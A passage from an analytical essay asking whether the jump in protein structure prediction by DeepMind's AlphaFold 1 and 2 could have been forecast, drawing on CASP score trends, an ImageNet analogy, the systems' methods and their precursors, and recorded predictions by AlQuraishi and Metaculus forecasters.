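This was an extreme case, but alignment depth also came to matter less for other targets. In 2018, every free-modeling target with more than one effective sequence per residue had a model with a GDT_TS above 50, and accuracy fell as alignments became shallower. In 2020 the best models showed no such decline, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. However, DeepMind's tests on a larger set of proteins found some loss of accuracy when alignments had fewer than about 30 sequences. Any forecast that treated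 shallow alignments as a lasting limit on most hard targets was therefore too pessimistic.

### Did the trend hold for everyone else?

The trend appears to have predicted the rest of the field's scores and missed only DeepMind's. At the usual pace, the forecast for 2018 was 50, and the runner-up scored about 50. The forecast for 2020 was 60, and the next best group after AlphaFold 2 scored about 62. That score is inferred from a *Science* report that AlphaFold 2's median on the hardest targets was 25 points above the next best. Betts (2020) opened the discussion among crystallographers, *alpha-Fold 2*, in which another member quoted the report.

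I think this reading is only half right, because the forecast was for the best group in the world, which was DeepMind. Excluding DeepMind after seeing the results changes what was forecast. A forecaster would have had to say in 2016 that the line applied to academic groups and that a newcomer might do better.

The fit also depends on assuming a gain of 10 points per round, and nothing in the scores before 2018 shows that this was the right number. Repeating the latest gain of 18 points would have given a forecast 8 points too high for the runner-up in 2018 and 14 points too high for the next best group in 2020.

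Other groups built on the paper and code that DeepMind published for AlphaFold 1, and by 2020 the best academic servers performed about as well as all groups together had in 2018. The 2020 score of 62 therefore does not show what academic groups would have achieved without DeepMind. They might have reached that score anyway, since Xu had published his distance method and Zhang had a strong folding program. AlQuraishi thought that without AlphaFold 1, the combined benefit of better predictions and better folding might not have appeared until 2020. That would have put the best group at about 58 in 2020, close to the forecast of 60.

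The harder targets of 2020 also made some progress harder to see, and the field looks stronger by another measure. For each of the 38 hard targets, Kinch and colleagues took the best first-ranked model from any group except DeepMind, and these models averaged 66.5. The corresponding figure for 2018, which included AlphaFold 1, was 62. So the best models from the rest of the field in 2020 scored higher on average than the best from all groups in 2018. *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment*, the assessors' slides by Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2020), likewise notes that other groups were predicting correct folds and beating the best available templates.

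DeepMind's lead grew whichever statistic is used. Its lead over the runner-up rose from about 8 points in 2018 to 25 in 2020, when it was 18 points ahead of the pooled best of all other groups. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) told the conference that the lead was largest on the hardest targets. For about 40 percent of the 38 hard targets, though, some other group came within 15 percent of AlphaFold 2's score.

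The usual pace of improvement predicted the leading academic groups' scores to within a few points. A forecast of the best score also had to allow for a new entrant, and the curves contained no information about how large that allowance should be.

### An analogy with image recognition

A forecaster at the end of 2018 could have looked at how image recognition progressed after its first big success with deep networks, as a possible guide to what would happen next in protein structure prediction. The residual networks behind the new contact maps had come from image recognition, and in 2019 Kryshtafovych and colleagues named image analysis and speech recognition as fields where deep learning had already been very effective.

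The standard contest in that field was ImageNet, in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 25.8 percent in 2011. A deep network cut it to 15.3 percent in 2012, and later networks cut it to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 3.6 in 2015. Several more drops of similar proportion followed the first.

For proteins, the equivalent of the error is the distance from 100 on GDT_TS, which was 42 points for AlphaFold 1. If 2018 was the protein field's equivalent of 2012, the error should have fallen over the next two years by the same proportion as the drop from 15.3 to 6.7 percent. That would have left an error of about 18 points in 2020, or a GDT_TS of about 82. This is closer to AlphaFold 2's mean of 84.6 than any forecast from the CASP scores themselves.

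But the forecast depends on how you match CASP's history to ImageNet's. CASP takes place every two years, while ImageNet was annual. If one round of CASP corresponds to one round of ImageNet, the error falls only as much as ImageNet's did from 2012 to 2013, and the forecast for 2020 is 68. If you instead start the comparison in 2016, when deep networks first did well in CASP's contact category, the forecast for 2018 is 74, far above AlphaFold 1's score. Depending on these choices, a forecaster could have predicted almost anything from ordinary progress to a near-solution.

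Contact maps are a better test of the analogy, because predicting them is the part of the problem most like image recognition. The best contact error in 2018 was 30 percent. If it had fallen in the same proportion as ImageNet's error did from 2012 to 2014, it would have been 13 percent in 2020, a precision of 87 percent. The actual precision was 67 percent. Harder targets explain part of the gap, but the analogy clearly failed where it should have worked best, so its success with structures was probably largely a coincidence.

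The two fields also differed in their data. ImageNet's networks learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas DeepMind had about 170,000 protein structures in 2020. AlQuraishi pointed out after the 2018 round that the rate of new structures was not increasing, so waiting for more would not help. Protein prediction was also limited by alignment depth, which has no equivalent in image recognition.

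The analogy with image recognition also has a selection problem. People remember image recognition because its progress continued for years, and a fair comparison would include fields in which deep learning brought one good result and then slower gains. In 2018 the analogy was a good reason to take the possibility of a second large jump seriously, perhaps more seriously than the CASP curves alone suggested, but it was no help in deciding whether to expect a score of 68 or 82.

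## Which parts of AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 existed beforehand

A forecaster could study the published methods as well as the CASP scores. A system built mostly from published parts is easier to anticipate than one that needs new ideas, and by that standard AlphaFold 1 was much easier to anticipate than AlphaFold 2.

### How AlphaFold 1 turned an alignment into a structure

AlphaFold 1 started the way most contact predictors did. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program fitted a Potts model to the target's alignment, much as CCMpred does. For each pair of residues, the network received all 484 coupling values (22 by 22 states in this version), a single score summarizing them, and information about the amino acids at both positions.

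The network had 220 residual blocks. Its three-by-three filters read cells spaced 1, 2, 4 and then 8 apart in successive blocks, so four blocks extended the reach by 15 positions and 20 blocks by 75. Twenty blocks were therefore more than enough, because the network only worked on regions of 64 by 64 residues. Cutting the maps into these regions at random offsets also turned each protein into thousands of different training examples, which helped because there were only 29,427 protein domains to train on.

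For each pair, the network divided the distances from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 ranges, each about 0.3 ångströms wide, and gave a probability for each. DeepMind's team then turned these distance distributions into a potential, a function that is low for structures that agree with the predictions:

V_distance = − Σ_ij ln [ P(d_ij | sequence, alignment) / P_ref(d_ij) ]

Here d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in a candidate structure, and P is the probability the network assigns to that distance. P_ref, the reference state, comes from a smaller network that receives only the protein's length and which residues are glycine. Suppose the main network assigns a probability of 40 percent to a distance of 6 ångströms and the reference assigns 2 percent. If the two residues are 6 ångströms apart in a structure, the pair adds −ln 20, or −3.0, to its score. If the probabilities at 15 ångströms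 are 1 and 5 percent, a pair at that distance adds +1.6. Without the reference, the sum over thousands of pairs would favor distances that are common in all proteins.

A smooth curve through these values lets a program calculate which direction lowers the potential. The backbone's shape depends on two angles per residue, or 300 numbers for a protein of 150 residues. The program adjusted all of them at once to lower the potential, a procedure called gradient descent. It also used two smaller terms, one for the angles that the network predicted and one from Rosetta that keeps atoms from overlapping. In CASP13 it ran gradient descent 5,000 times per protein, often restarting from one of the best structures so far with random changes to the angles.

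On a test set of 377 domains, this procedure reached a mean TM-score of 0.64. Removing the distance term lowered the score to 0.27, while removing any one of the other terms, or the reference state, changed it only slightly.

### Old parts and new parts

| Part of AlphaFold 1 | Earlier or parallel work | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Full table of couplings as input | Golkov and colleagues, 2016 | Published |
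| Deep residual network over the map | Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Published, with fewer layers |
| Distance distributions from couplings | Xu; David Jones's group | Several groups at about the same time |
| Potential from a network's predicted distances | Feng Zhao and Jinbo Xu, 2012 | Published, but without couplings |
| Reference state | Statistical potentials of the 1990s | Published |
| Gradient descent on the whole chain, using that potential | NEMO, under review in late 2018 | New in this form |

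Distance prediction was clearly the next step for the field. Pearce and Zhang name three predictors that extended residual networks from contacts to distances in the 2018 round of CASP: RaptorX-Contact, DMPfold and AlphaFold 1. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi thought that Xu and DeepMind had arrived at the idea independently. DMPfold is weaker evidence of independent discovery because Jones, whose group developed it, also advised DeepMind. According to *A General Framework to Learn Tertiary Structure for Protein Sequence Characterization*, the top four groups in free modeling all used contacts or distances from deep networks.

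DeepMind's potential also had a precedent. In 2012, Zhao and Xu used a neural network's distance predictions to build a potential for ranking candidate structures. Their network did not use coevolution data, so its distances were presumably much less accurate. Xu therefore had experience with both parts of DeepMind's method, but his 2018 program used the predicted distances only to set limits for structure-building software.

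The simplicity of the folding step was the least expected part of AlphaFold 1. Researchers usually fed predicted contacts into elaborate programs that tried out thousands of fragments of known structures, and DeepMind's team began the 2018 round the same way. It began using gradient descent partway through, from target T0975 onwards. Senior and colleagues later found that gradient descent had done better than their fragment method in every target category. If the developers themselves discovered this during the contest, an outsider could hardly have counted on it, although Xu's preprint from that November also showed that good distance predictions made long simulations unnecessary.

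The fine resolution of the distances mattered little for folding. When Senior and colleagues merged the 64 distance ranges into fewer, wider ones before folding, accuracy dropped only once there were fewer than six. The network had still learned from all 64 ranges, so this result doesn't show that predicting distances was unimportant.

### Could Xu and Zhang have matched AlphaFold 1?

AlQuraishi argued that by 2018 Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. His comparison of the three systems shows that each group had only half of that knowledge.

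| | Zhang's group | Xu's group | AlphaFold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network predicts | Contacts | Distances | Distances |
| Folding step | I-TASSER, an elaborate simulation | Simple software that satisfies distance limits | Gradient descent on a learned potential |
| Uses known structures as templates | Yes | No | No |

Zhang's group came second using only predicted contacts because its folding program was so good. Xu had better predictions but a basic folding program. Academic groups kept their methods to themselves until the results were out, so nobody combined Xu's predictions with Zhang's folding program. AlQuraishi called this idea highly speculative, but there is now some evidence to test it with.

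The most direct evidence comes from DeepMind's conference slides. *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, gives AlphaFold 1's contact precision on the 31 free-modeling domains as 44.7 percent over the top L long-range pairs and 57.9 percent over the top L/2. Next to these figures it lists differences of 0.0 and 0.1 points, apparently from the best other group. Senior and colleagues later recalculated the figures with updated domain boundaries and reported that AlphaFold 1 was ahead. Either way, its lead in contacts was small compared with its lead in structures, where it reached a TM-score of 0.7 on 24 of 43 hard domains and the next best group did so on 14.

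Much of AlphaFold 1's advantage probably came from predicting distances and using them well, rather than from a better network. AlQuraishi guessed that about half the gain came from such ideas and half from engineering the network. The contact scores suggest that the network's share was less than half, but they are inconclusive because contact precision doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are beyond 8 ångströms.

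DeepMind found that, with accurate distances, a simple procedure beat fragment assembly. This also suggests that Xu did not need Zhang's folding program and might have gained more by using his own distance distributions in full. Xu set his distance limits from the mean and spread of each distribution, which discards its shape, including any second peak. AlQuraishi wrote that Xu used only the most likely distance for each pair, but this is incorrect.

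Later results show that academic groups could get this far. *Improved protein structure prediction by deep learning irrespective of co-evolution information* (Xu, Mcpartlon and Li) reports correct folds for 26 of 32 free-modeling targets from the 2018 round, using deeper and wider residual networks and better model building. Contact precision over the top L/5 pairs was above 80 percent, compared with just over 70 percent for the best group in the contest. But this wasn't a blind test, and the group had time to learn from AlphaFold 1.

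By 2020, Baker's and Zhang's groups had both done roughly what AlQuraishi described. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference, says that both groups predicted a potential with deep learning and minimised it with their own programs, Rosetta and I-TASSER. The best group other than DeepMind scored about 62 that year, a little above AlphaFold 1's 58 and on harder targets. This supports a modest version of AlQuraishi's claim, that academic groups could have matched AlphaFold 1 by 2020, perhaps even without DeepMind's example, but it gives no reason to think they would have matched AlphaFold 2.

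### AlphaFold 2 reads the alignment itself

In 2020, most methods still predicted contacts or distances first and built the structure in a separate step (Du, 2021, on the trRosetta server). DeepMind dropped this separation in AlphaFold 2, which *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls "a completely different model" from the 2018 AlphaFold.

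AlphaFold 1 reduced the alignment to a table of couplings before the network received it. AlphaFold 2 works on the aligned sequences themselves, in a grid with one row per sequence and one column per residue. (Very deep alignments need some condensing first.) Each cell holds a list of numbers that the network revises in layer after layer, using a technique called attention:

new_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, with w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

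The network computes three lists of numbers from each cell: a query q, a key k and a value v. The more closely cell i's query matches cell j's key, the more weight cell j's value gets in the new content of cell i. A convolutional network sets these weights by position, but here they depend on the cells' contents, so two distant cells can influence each other directly.

An alignment of 128 sequences and 256 residues has 32,768 cells, so comparing every cell with every other would involve about a billion ordered pairs. AlphaFold 2 uses axial attention, which compares each cell with those in its row in one step and those in its column in another. This requires only about 12.6 million comparisons for the same alignment.

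AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, ranked the use of the raw alignment first among AlphaFold 2's innovations, though he had only the few details DeepMind had given. He suggested that the network could learn to ignore sequences that did not belong in the alignment, and could pick up patterns involving three or more positions, which a table of pairs leaves out. He thought it could also use the many sequences that cover a single domain to model that domain, and the fewer that cover the whole protein to work out how the domains fit together. That would address the problem that hurt MetaPSICOV in 2014, when relatives of an easy domain filled the alignment of a hard one.

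### Pairs and triangles

AlphaFold 2 also keeps a second grid, with a cell for each pair of residues. The two grids exchange information in every one of the network's 48 main blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call Evoformer blocks. To update the cell for residues i and j, the network combines columns i and j of the alignment grid, sequence by sequence:

update_ij = Σ_s a_si ⊗ b_sj

Here a and b are lists of numbers computed from the cells of sequence s, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. If the lists recorded which amino acid each sequence has at the two positions, this sum would count how often each combination occurs, and coupling analysis starts from those counts. AlphaFold 2's calculation therefore includes the old pair statistic as a special case, but AlphaFold 2 learns how to compute the lists and repeats the calculation as it refines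 its representation of the structure.

The pair grid has its own updates, which work on triangles of residues because the three distances in a triangle limit each other. One kind revises the entry for A–C by multiplying numbers from the A–B and B–C entries and summing over every residue B. The other uses attention, with weights that also depend on the third side of the triangle. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone was enough for high accuracy, but using both was better.

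Coupling analysis uses the same triangles to remove false correlations. A network that combines pairs in threes could learn both to remove these correlations and to make distances consistent, without anyone programming either rule.

The pair grid also affects the attention weights in the alignment grid. A provisional estimate of the structure can therefore change which parts of the alignment the network uses next, whereas in AlphaFold 1 information flowed only from the alignment to the distances.

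### From the grids to atoms

The last part of the network, the structure module, produces coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. They don't have to stay joined in a chain during these rounds, so the network can correct different parts of the protein at once. A conventional physics program then corrects the remaining errors in the bonds, but this doesn't raise the GDT_TS.

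The attention in this module works on points in space, and rotating or shifting the whole protein does not change the result. Otherwise, the network would have to learn every structure again in every orientation.

Jumper and colleagues measure errors in training by lining up the predicted and true structures on one residue at a time and comparing the positions of all the other atoms. This also teaches the network to distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which distances alone can't do because they are the same in both.

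AlphaFold 2 is trained end to end, so the error in the final structure is used to adjust the whole system, from the structure module back through the two grids to the layers that read the alignment. AlphaFold 1's network was trained to predict distances accurately, but its training didn't distinguish the errors that would spoil the fold from those that wouldn't.

AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, a step the team calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted structure after each block, which gave 192 intermediate structures over four passes. For target T1024, the right structure appeared within the first few layers. For T1064, the coronavirus protein on which other groups failed, the network rearranged helices and strands through almost its full depth before reaching the right structure.

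The team also made its own training data. A first version of the network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences without known structures, and the team kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from experimental structures. This method, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably. The team also trained the network to predict residues hidden in the alignment, much as language models learn by filling in missing words.

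### Precursors, including two that had failed

Most of these techniques came from outside biology. Google researchers introduced the attention-based transformer for translation in 2017, and others had since adapted it to images and proteins. Jumper and colleagues took self-distillation from image recognition and the hidden-residue exercise from a language model called BERT, and they relate recycling to earlier work in computer vision. Shen and colleagues at Tencent also used axial attention, as AlphaFold 2 did, adding layers of it to a residual network that predicted contacts and distances. By 2020, it was reasonable to expect attention to spread to structure prediction.

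End-to-end prediction had two clear precedents, and neither had worked well. AlQuraishi's recurrent geometric network, or RGN, predicted a protein's backbone angles from its sequence and the amino acid frequencies in its alignment, then built the structure piece by piece, all within milliseconds. NEMO, by John Ingraham, Chris Sander, Debora Marks and colleagues, learned an energy function and a folding simulation together by passing corrections back through a few hundred simulation steps.

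AlQuraishi entered RGN in the 2018 round, where it did poorly. CASP's automatic checks rejected its raw models because many angles were physically impossible, so he had to repair the models with Rosetta, which changed the structures. On one target the overall shape was good, but local errors brought the GDT_TS down to 34. He thought RGN ranked low mainly because it didn't use coevolution, which larger databases had made more valuable.

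NEMO did not use coevolution either. In 2020, AlQuraishi said that leaving it out may have been a strategic mistake in both projects. At the end of 2018, end-to-end prediction and coevolution existed in separate lines of work, but the coevolution methods had just performed better by a wide margin in the blind test. Combining the two was an obvious experiment, but there was little evidence that it would produce a large gain in accuracy.

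The structure module also had precedents. Other researchers had developed networks whose results don't depend on how an object is rotated, and a transformer of this kind appeared shortly before the 2020 results. At least one competing group, AlQuraishi's, had been working on a similar approach for two years, but the computing it required slowed them down, and it isn't clear when the work would have succeeded.

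### Did one part carry the gain?

Jumper and colleagues tested this with ablations. They removed or replaced one part of the network, retrained it and measured the loss in accuracy. They compared each version with the average of three complete networks on 87 domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 newer protein chains without a close template. They concluded that several different mechanisms contributed to the network's accuracy.

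Some parts turned out to matter little. Averaging several runs of the network for each protein, as DeepMind did in the contest, made almost no difference, and leaving it out made predictions eight times faster. For the sequence databases, Jumper and colleagues give exact figures:

| Change to the alignments | Change in mean GDT on the CASP14 proteins |
|---|---|
| Without BFD | −0.4 |
| Without MGnify | −0.7 |
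| Without both | −6.1 |

MGnify, like BFD, is a large collection that includes metagenomic sequences. Either could almost replace the other, so removing only one barely changed accuracy. Removing both also made little difference for most proteins, but a few lost more than 20 points. Better databases can't explain the lead, because the average loss of 6 points without both is small compared with DeepMind's 25-point lead on the hardest targets, and several other teams also used BFD.

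The table also shows that adding up the losses from single ablations can understate what components contribute together. Someone who had only removed the databases one at a time would have estimated their combined value at about 1 point instead of 6. Parts of the network can compensate for each other in the same way, as the two triangle updates do.

AlQuraishi joked in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind used all of the available ideas. A forecaster who correctly picked out attention or end-to-end training still could not have calculated the effect of a dozen such choices working together. Finding out required building the system, which gave a large advantage to a team that could test many combinations quickly.

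The computing for a single training run was less of an obstacle. Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for about 11 days. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), Carlos Outeiral, who reviewed their paper for publication, puts the cost at about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Many laboratories could have raised that sum, but not enough for all the trial runs that must have come first.

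### The shortage of new structures

AlQuraishi observed that new structures were not arriving any faster, which was also a reason to doubt that progress would continue after 2018. He saw no reason to expect the trend to last without new conceptual breakthroughs.

AlphaFold 1 used a copy of the Protein Data Bank from 15 March 2018, and AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures released by 30 April 2018, so DeepMind added only about six weeks' worth of new experimental structures to the training data. AlphaFold 2 could also look up newer structures as templates, but it did well on proteins without templates too. The improvement in what the network learned therefore came from using nearly the same archive better.

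Older data would have been almost good enough for AlphaFold 1 as well, so the main thing missing for both systems was the method. According to Evans and colleagues, replacing data from before the 2016 round with the latest data raised contact precision by roughly 4 percent. A single network reached 50.7 percent on 27 free-modeling domains from 2016, so with the older data it would have reached about 47 to 49 percent. For AlphaFold 2, even much of BFD came from databases released in 2017.

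According to the Oxford blog post, DeepMind's team built known constraints into the network, such as triangle updates and insensitivity to rotation, so that the network would not have to learn them from a small archive of structures. The team also used self-distillation to make up for the shortage of structures with sequences, which were plentiful.

OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, later showed that this design needs little structural data. Its developers retrained the network on random subsets of the about 132,000 unique structures then in the archive, and 10,000 protein chains, less than 8 percent of the total, were enough to come close to the accuracy of the full set. The chains still came with their alignments, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could reach this accuracy with fewer sequences.

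Nobody could have run this test in 2018. But the argument from slow data growth depended on the assumption that networks would keep needing about as many structures to reach a given accuracy, and forecasters could already have questioned it. AlQuraishi allowed for this with an exception for conceptual breakthroughs. A forecaster who ignored that exception would have predicted a plateau just before the largest improvement in CASP's history.

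### Is AlphaFold 2 still a coevolution method?

*How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, a 2024 review, calls AlphaFold 2 "a radical departure" from earlier methods. That is true of the architecture, but the main input was still an alignment of related sequences.

AlphaFold 1 depended on coevolution. Without features from the alignment, its contact precision on the 27 domains fell from 50.7 to 13.6 percent. AlphaFold 2 needs far fewer sequences. In late 2020, AlQuraishi thought alignment depth had almost no effect on its accuracy, but Jumper and colleagues later found that accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30 effective sequences and improved little above 100. For a protein of 150 residues, the 2013 rule of thumb required roughly 25 times as many sequences as that lower threshold, although the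 studies count sequences differently.

Jumper and colleagues suspect that the alignment helps the network find roughly the right structure early on, but matters much less for refining it to high accuracy. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found support for this by giving AlphaFold 2 candidate structures of a protein without an alignment. Its confidence scores ranked the good candidates above the bad ones very accurately. They concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function, which can be used to tell good structures from bad ones, and that it uses coevolution mainly to search for a good structure.

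Designed proteins fit this account. They have no evolutionary history, yet researchers use AlphaFold 2 to check whether a designed sequence will fold as intended. Outeiral explains that designers choose simple, well-behaved folds, which are easy to search for, so the learned scoring is enough. T1064, which AlphaFold 2 predicted well from only about 12 effective sequences, is harder to explain this way because it is a natural protein.

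Outeiral nevertheless argues that coevolution was the fundamental reason AlphaFold 2 succeeded and is now holding the field back. In his view, the models have mostly learned how proteins are related and much less about the physics that holds them together. His strongest evidence concerns AlphaFold 3 (2024) and similar models, which also predict how proteins bind other molecules. In a 2025 study, researchers replaced every residue in the pocket where the protein CDK2 binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, with glycine, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place. All four models they tested still put ATP in the same spot. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky residues instead, the models kept ATP there even though the atoms collided.

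These tests show a serious weakness in predicting how proteins bind small molecules, for which there is no coevolution signal to use. They are weaker evidence about single chains, where Roney and Ovchinnikov's result and the success with designed proteins suggest that AlphaFold 2 learned something general about what a folded protein looks like.

If this division is right, the coevolution studies gave good reason to expect one part of AlphaFold 2, the search for the right fold. The other part was a learned model of structural detail, and nothing in the contact literature indicated that a network could learn one from the structures already in the archive.

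## What forecasters said before each result

Someone could have made the extrapolations and comparisons above at the time, but there are few records of what people actually predicted. No numerical forecast of the 2018 scores seems to survive from before that round. For 2020, the record consists of one written forecast by a competitor, a public forecasting question with a distant deadline, and several recollections from after the result.

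### DeepMind's public interest in proteins

DeepMind announced its interest in protein folding more than a year before the 2018 results. On 18 October 2017, David Silver, who led DeepMind's Go project, and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, introduced a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The researchers suggested that similar techniques could work on other structured problems. Technology Networks' *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero* quotes their examples, starting with protein folding, followed by energy consumption and new materials.

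Hassabis was more definite with reporters. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Superpowerful AI Sets Its Sights on Drug Discovery* (2017), he said the company planned to apply an algorithm based on AlphaGo Zero to real-world problems, "starting with protein folding". He also said several researchers had already moved from the Go project to practical applications.

By early 2018, anyone who followed DeepMind had good reason to think it was working on proteins, but that didn't mean it would enter CASP, let alone win.

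Someone who took the 2017 announcements at face value would also have expected the right company to succeed, but by the wrong method. AlphaGo Zero makes its own training data by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine who wins each game. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Silver says that working without human data and expertise removes a constraint, and Hassabis calls this approach crucial to using the program beyond Go. But a program can't use a simple rule to check whether a predicted protein structure is right. AlphaFold 1 instead learned from known structures and relied on coevolution.

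A forecaster at the end of 2016 didn't even have these announcements, which came ten months later. *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures* (Feldman, 2018) reports that AlphaFold had been two years in the making, so the project was just starting when the CASP12 scores came out. Even after AlphaFold 2, Fortune (2020) introduced DeepMind as a company "best known for playing games".

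### The favourite in 2018

Some participants expected Jinbo Xu's method to win the 2018 round. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi recalls a "buzz" about this and connects it with Xu's preprint on distance prediction, posted that November. The contest's regular season had ended long before, so they were guessing how predictions already submitted would rank. Their guess included no score, and AlQuraishi recorded it only after the conference.

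Xu's group came neither first nor second, so the guess was wrong about the winner, but it was right about the method. AlQuraishi considered distance prediction, the main advance in Xu's preprint, a key ingredient of AlphaFold 1.

At the conference, at least one researcher asked AlQuraishi, "What just happened?" He says most of the academics he spoke to felt the same way. By his account, many first feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant insight they had all missed, then were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to what most of the field was already thinking. Finally, they played down the result and credited it to Alphabet's resources.

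The experts' relief is evidence that the direction of AlphaFold 1 was foreseeable, since they recognised the ideas as soon as they heard them. The evidence is fairly weak, because recognising an idea is much easier than picking it out in advance from the others under discussion. Their relief also doesn't explain why the winner and the margin surprised them.

AlQuraishi later changed his view of how surprising AlphaFold 1 had been. In 2018 he called it an "anomalous leap". Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that it fit the usual expectations of academic progress, though at a faster rate. The 2018 scores had not changed, but he could now compare them with AlphaFold 2's. Judgments made after AlphaFold 2 are therefore a poor guide to how surprising AlphaFold 1 was when it appeared.

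### AlQuraishi's forecast for 2022

The 2018 post also contains the best forecast written between the two results. AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold 1 continued, the problem might count as solved in about two more rounds, or four years. By "solved" he meant predicting the protein's overall shape correctly, which he put at a mean GDT_TS of about 85.

The estimates from his chart show roughly how he could have reached that number. The top group gained about 2 points in 2014, 18 in 2016 and 18 in 2018, an average of nearly 13. At that pace, AlphaFold 1's score of 58 would rise to about 71 in 2020 and 83 in 2022.

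AlphaFold 2's mean score on the hard targets of 2020 was 84.6. The forecast was almost exactly right about the level, but its date was two years too late. Its implied figure for 2020 was about 14 points too low.

AlQuraishi doubted that the trend would last without new conceptual breakthroughs, and he noted that the field was much further from a solution on GDT_HA, the stricter score.

Another caveat, from AlQuraishi, was that people might have left the conference a little too optimistic, because DeepMind could enter the field only once and the benefit of its excellent engineering might not come again. This was sensible, since a strong newcomer can bring years of progress from another field in one step and then advance at the same pace as everyone else. But DeepMind's second gain, about 27 points, was 50% larger than its first.

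AlQuraishi's forecast is hard to score because it has so many conditions. He gave no probability that the trend would hold, and he clearly had doubts. The forecast is best read as an extrapolation he considered possible.

The organisers also saw the 2018 results as a major advance before they knew about AlphaFold 2. In October 2019, Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the progress in modeling without templates "dramatic". A reader of either assessment would have expected further improvement, but only AlQuraishi's post gave a score and a date for it.

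### What AlQuraishi said he had expected

After the 2020 results, people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as proof that he had predicted them. He replied that he "most certainly had not". He said he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, although he had never written this down.

He also wrote that shortly before the conference he had heard DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved. He didn't know the score and assumed a median of about 80. A few days later he learned that it was 92.4. He wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast.

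| Expectation | When AlQuraishi recorded it | AlphaFold 2 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS of about 85 in 2022, if the trend held | 2018 | 84.6 on hard targets |
| Median error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | After the 2020 result | 1.6 ångströms |
| GDT_TS above 90 for most targets in the late 2020s | After the 2020 result | Median of 92.4 |
| Median GDT_TS of about 80 in 2020, from the news that DeepMind would claim a solution | After the 2020 result | Median of 92.4 |

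Only the first row is a forecast that anyone could have checked in advance. The others depend on AlQuraishi's memory, and people who know an outcome often misremember what they expected. But hindsight usually makes people think they saw a result coming, whereas he turned down credit that others offered him. The 2018 post also supports his account, since it already described accurate detail as much further off than the overall shape.

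His recollections don't quite match his written forecast. If every residue in a model is just under 4 ångströms out of place, the model scores 0 percent at the two strict cutoffs and 100 percent at the two loose ones, for a GDT_TS of 50. A model with an average error of 4 ångströms can score 85 only if most of it is very accurate and a small part is badly wrong. So a median error of 4 ångströms was probably a more modest expectation than a mean score of 85. In 2020 he also summarised his old forecast as a median between 70 and 90, which is looser than what he had written.

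The guess of 80 was 12 points too low, even though it came only days or weeks before the result, from a competitor who had followed the field for years and knew that DeepMind would claim a solution. When he heard the word "solved", he took it to mean that DeepMind had done in two years what he had expected to take four.

AlQuraishi explained his mistake by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, experts know what has to be done, even if the work is enormous. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution, so it may take a year, a decade or a century. He had thought he understood structure prediction well enough to estimate the pace of progress, but the problem turned out to be easier than he and others expected. He said he might even have thought such accuracy impossible without physics-based methods such as molecular dynamics.

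He also rejected a popular comparison of AlphaFold 2 to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. He thought the protein field's nearest equivalent to that breakthrough was the 2016 work on contact maps from Xu's group, and that AlphaFold 2 was more like having 2020's image recognition in 2012. If he was right, people who had learned from image recognition to expect rapid progress after a first success would still have expected too little.

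This evidence comes mostly from one person, AlQuraishi. He named eight researchers outside DeepMind who were at least as qualified as he was to speak for the field, and asked readers to look for other views. He also reported that most people at the 2020 conference seemed to accept DeepMind's claim to have solved structure prediction for single protein chains, which shows how impressed they were but not what they had expected.

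### An 80 percent chance by 2031

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events. One of its questions is, "Will there be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031?" According to Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has studied AI forecasting, the combined forecast had been above 80 percent since early 2019. He concluded in 2021 that the breakthrough itself had not greatly surprised these forecasters, but its early date probably had.

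Barnett also noted that AlphaFold 2 didn't strictly meet the 2031 question's definition of a breakthrough. The page for another Metaculus question, *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), listed the 2031 question at 99 percent in October 2025. The 2031 question was apparently still open almost five years after AlphaFold 2, which fits Barnett's reading.

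The site's users deserve credit for predicting the direction. By early 2019 they knew AlphaFold 1's score, so they were predicting that progress would continue far enough, which AlQuraishi saw no real reason to assume. But a probability for a twelve-year period contains almost no information about the date. Six CASP rounds would take place before 2031, and forecasters who agreed on 80 percent overall could have given very different probabilities for the first. The figures below are invented to show the range.

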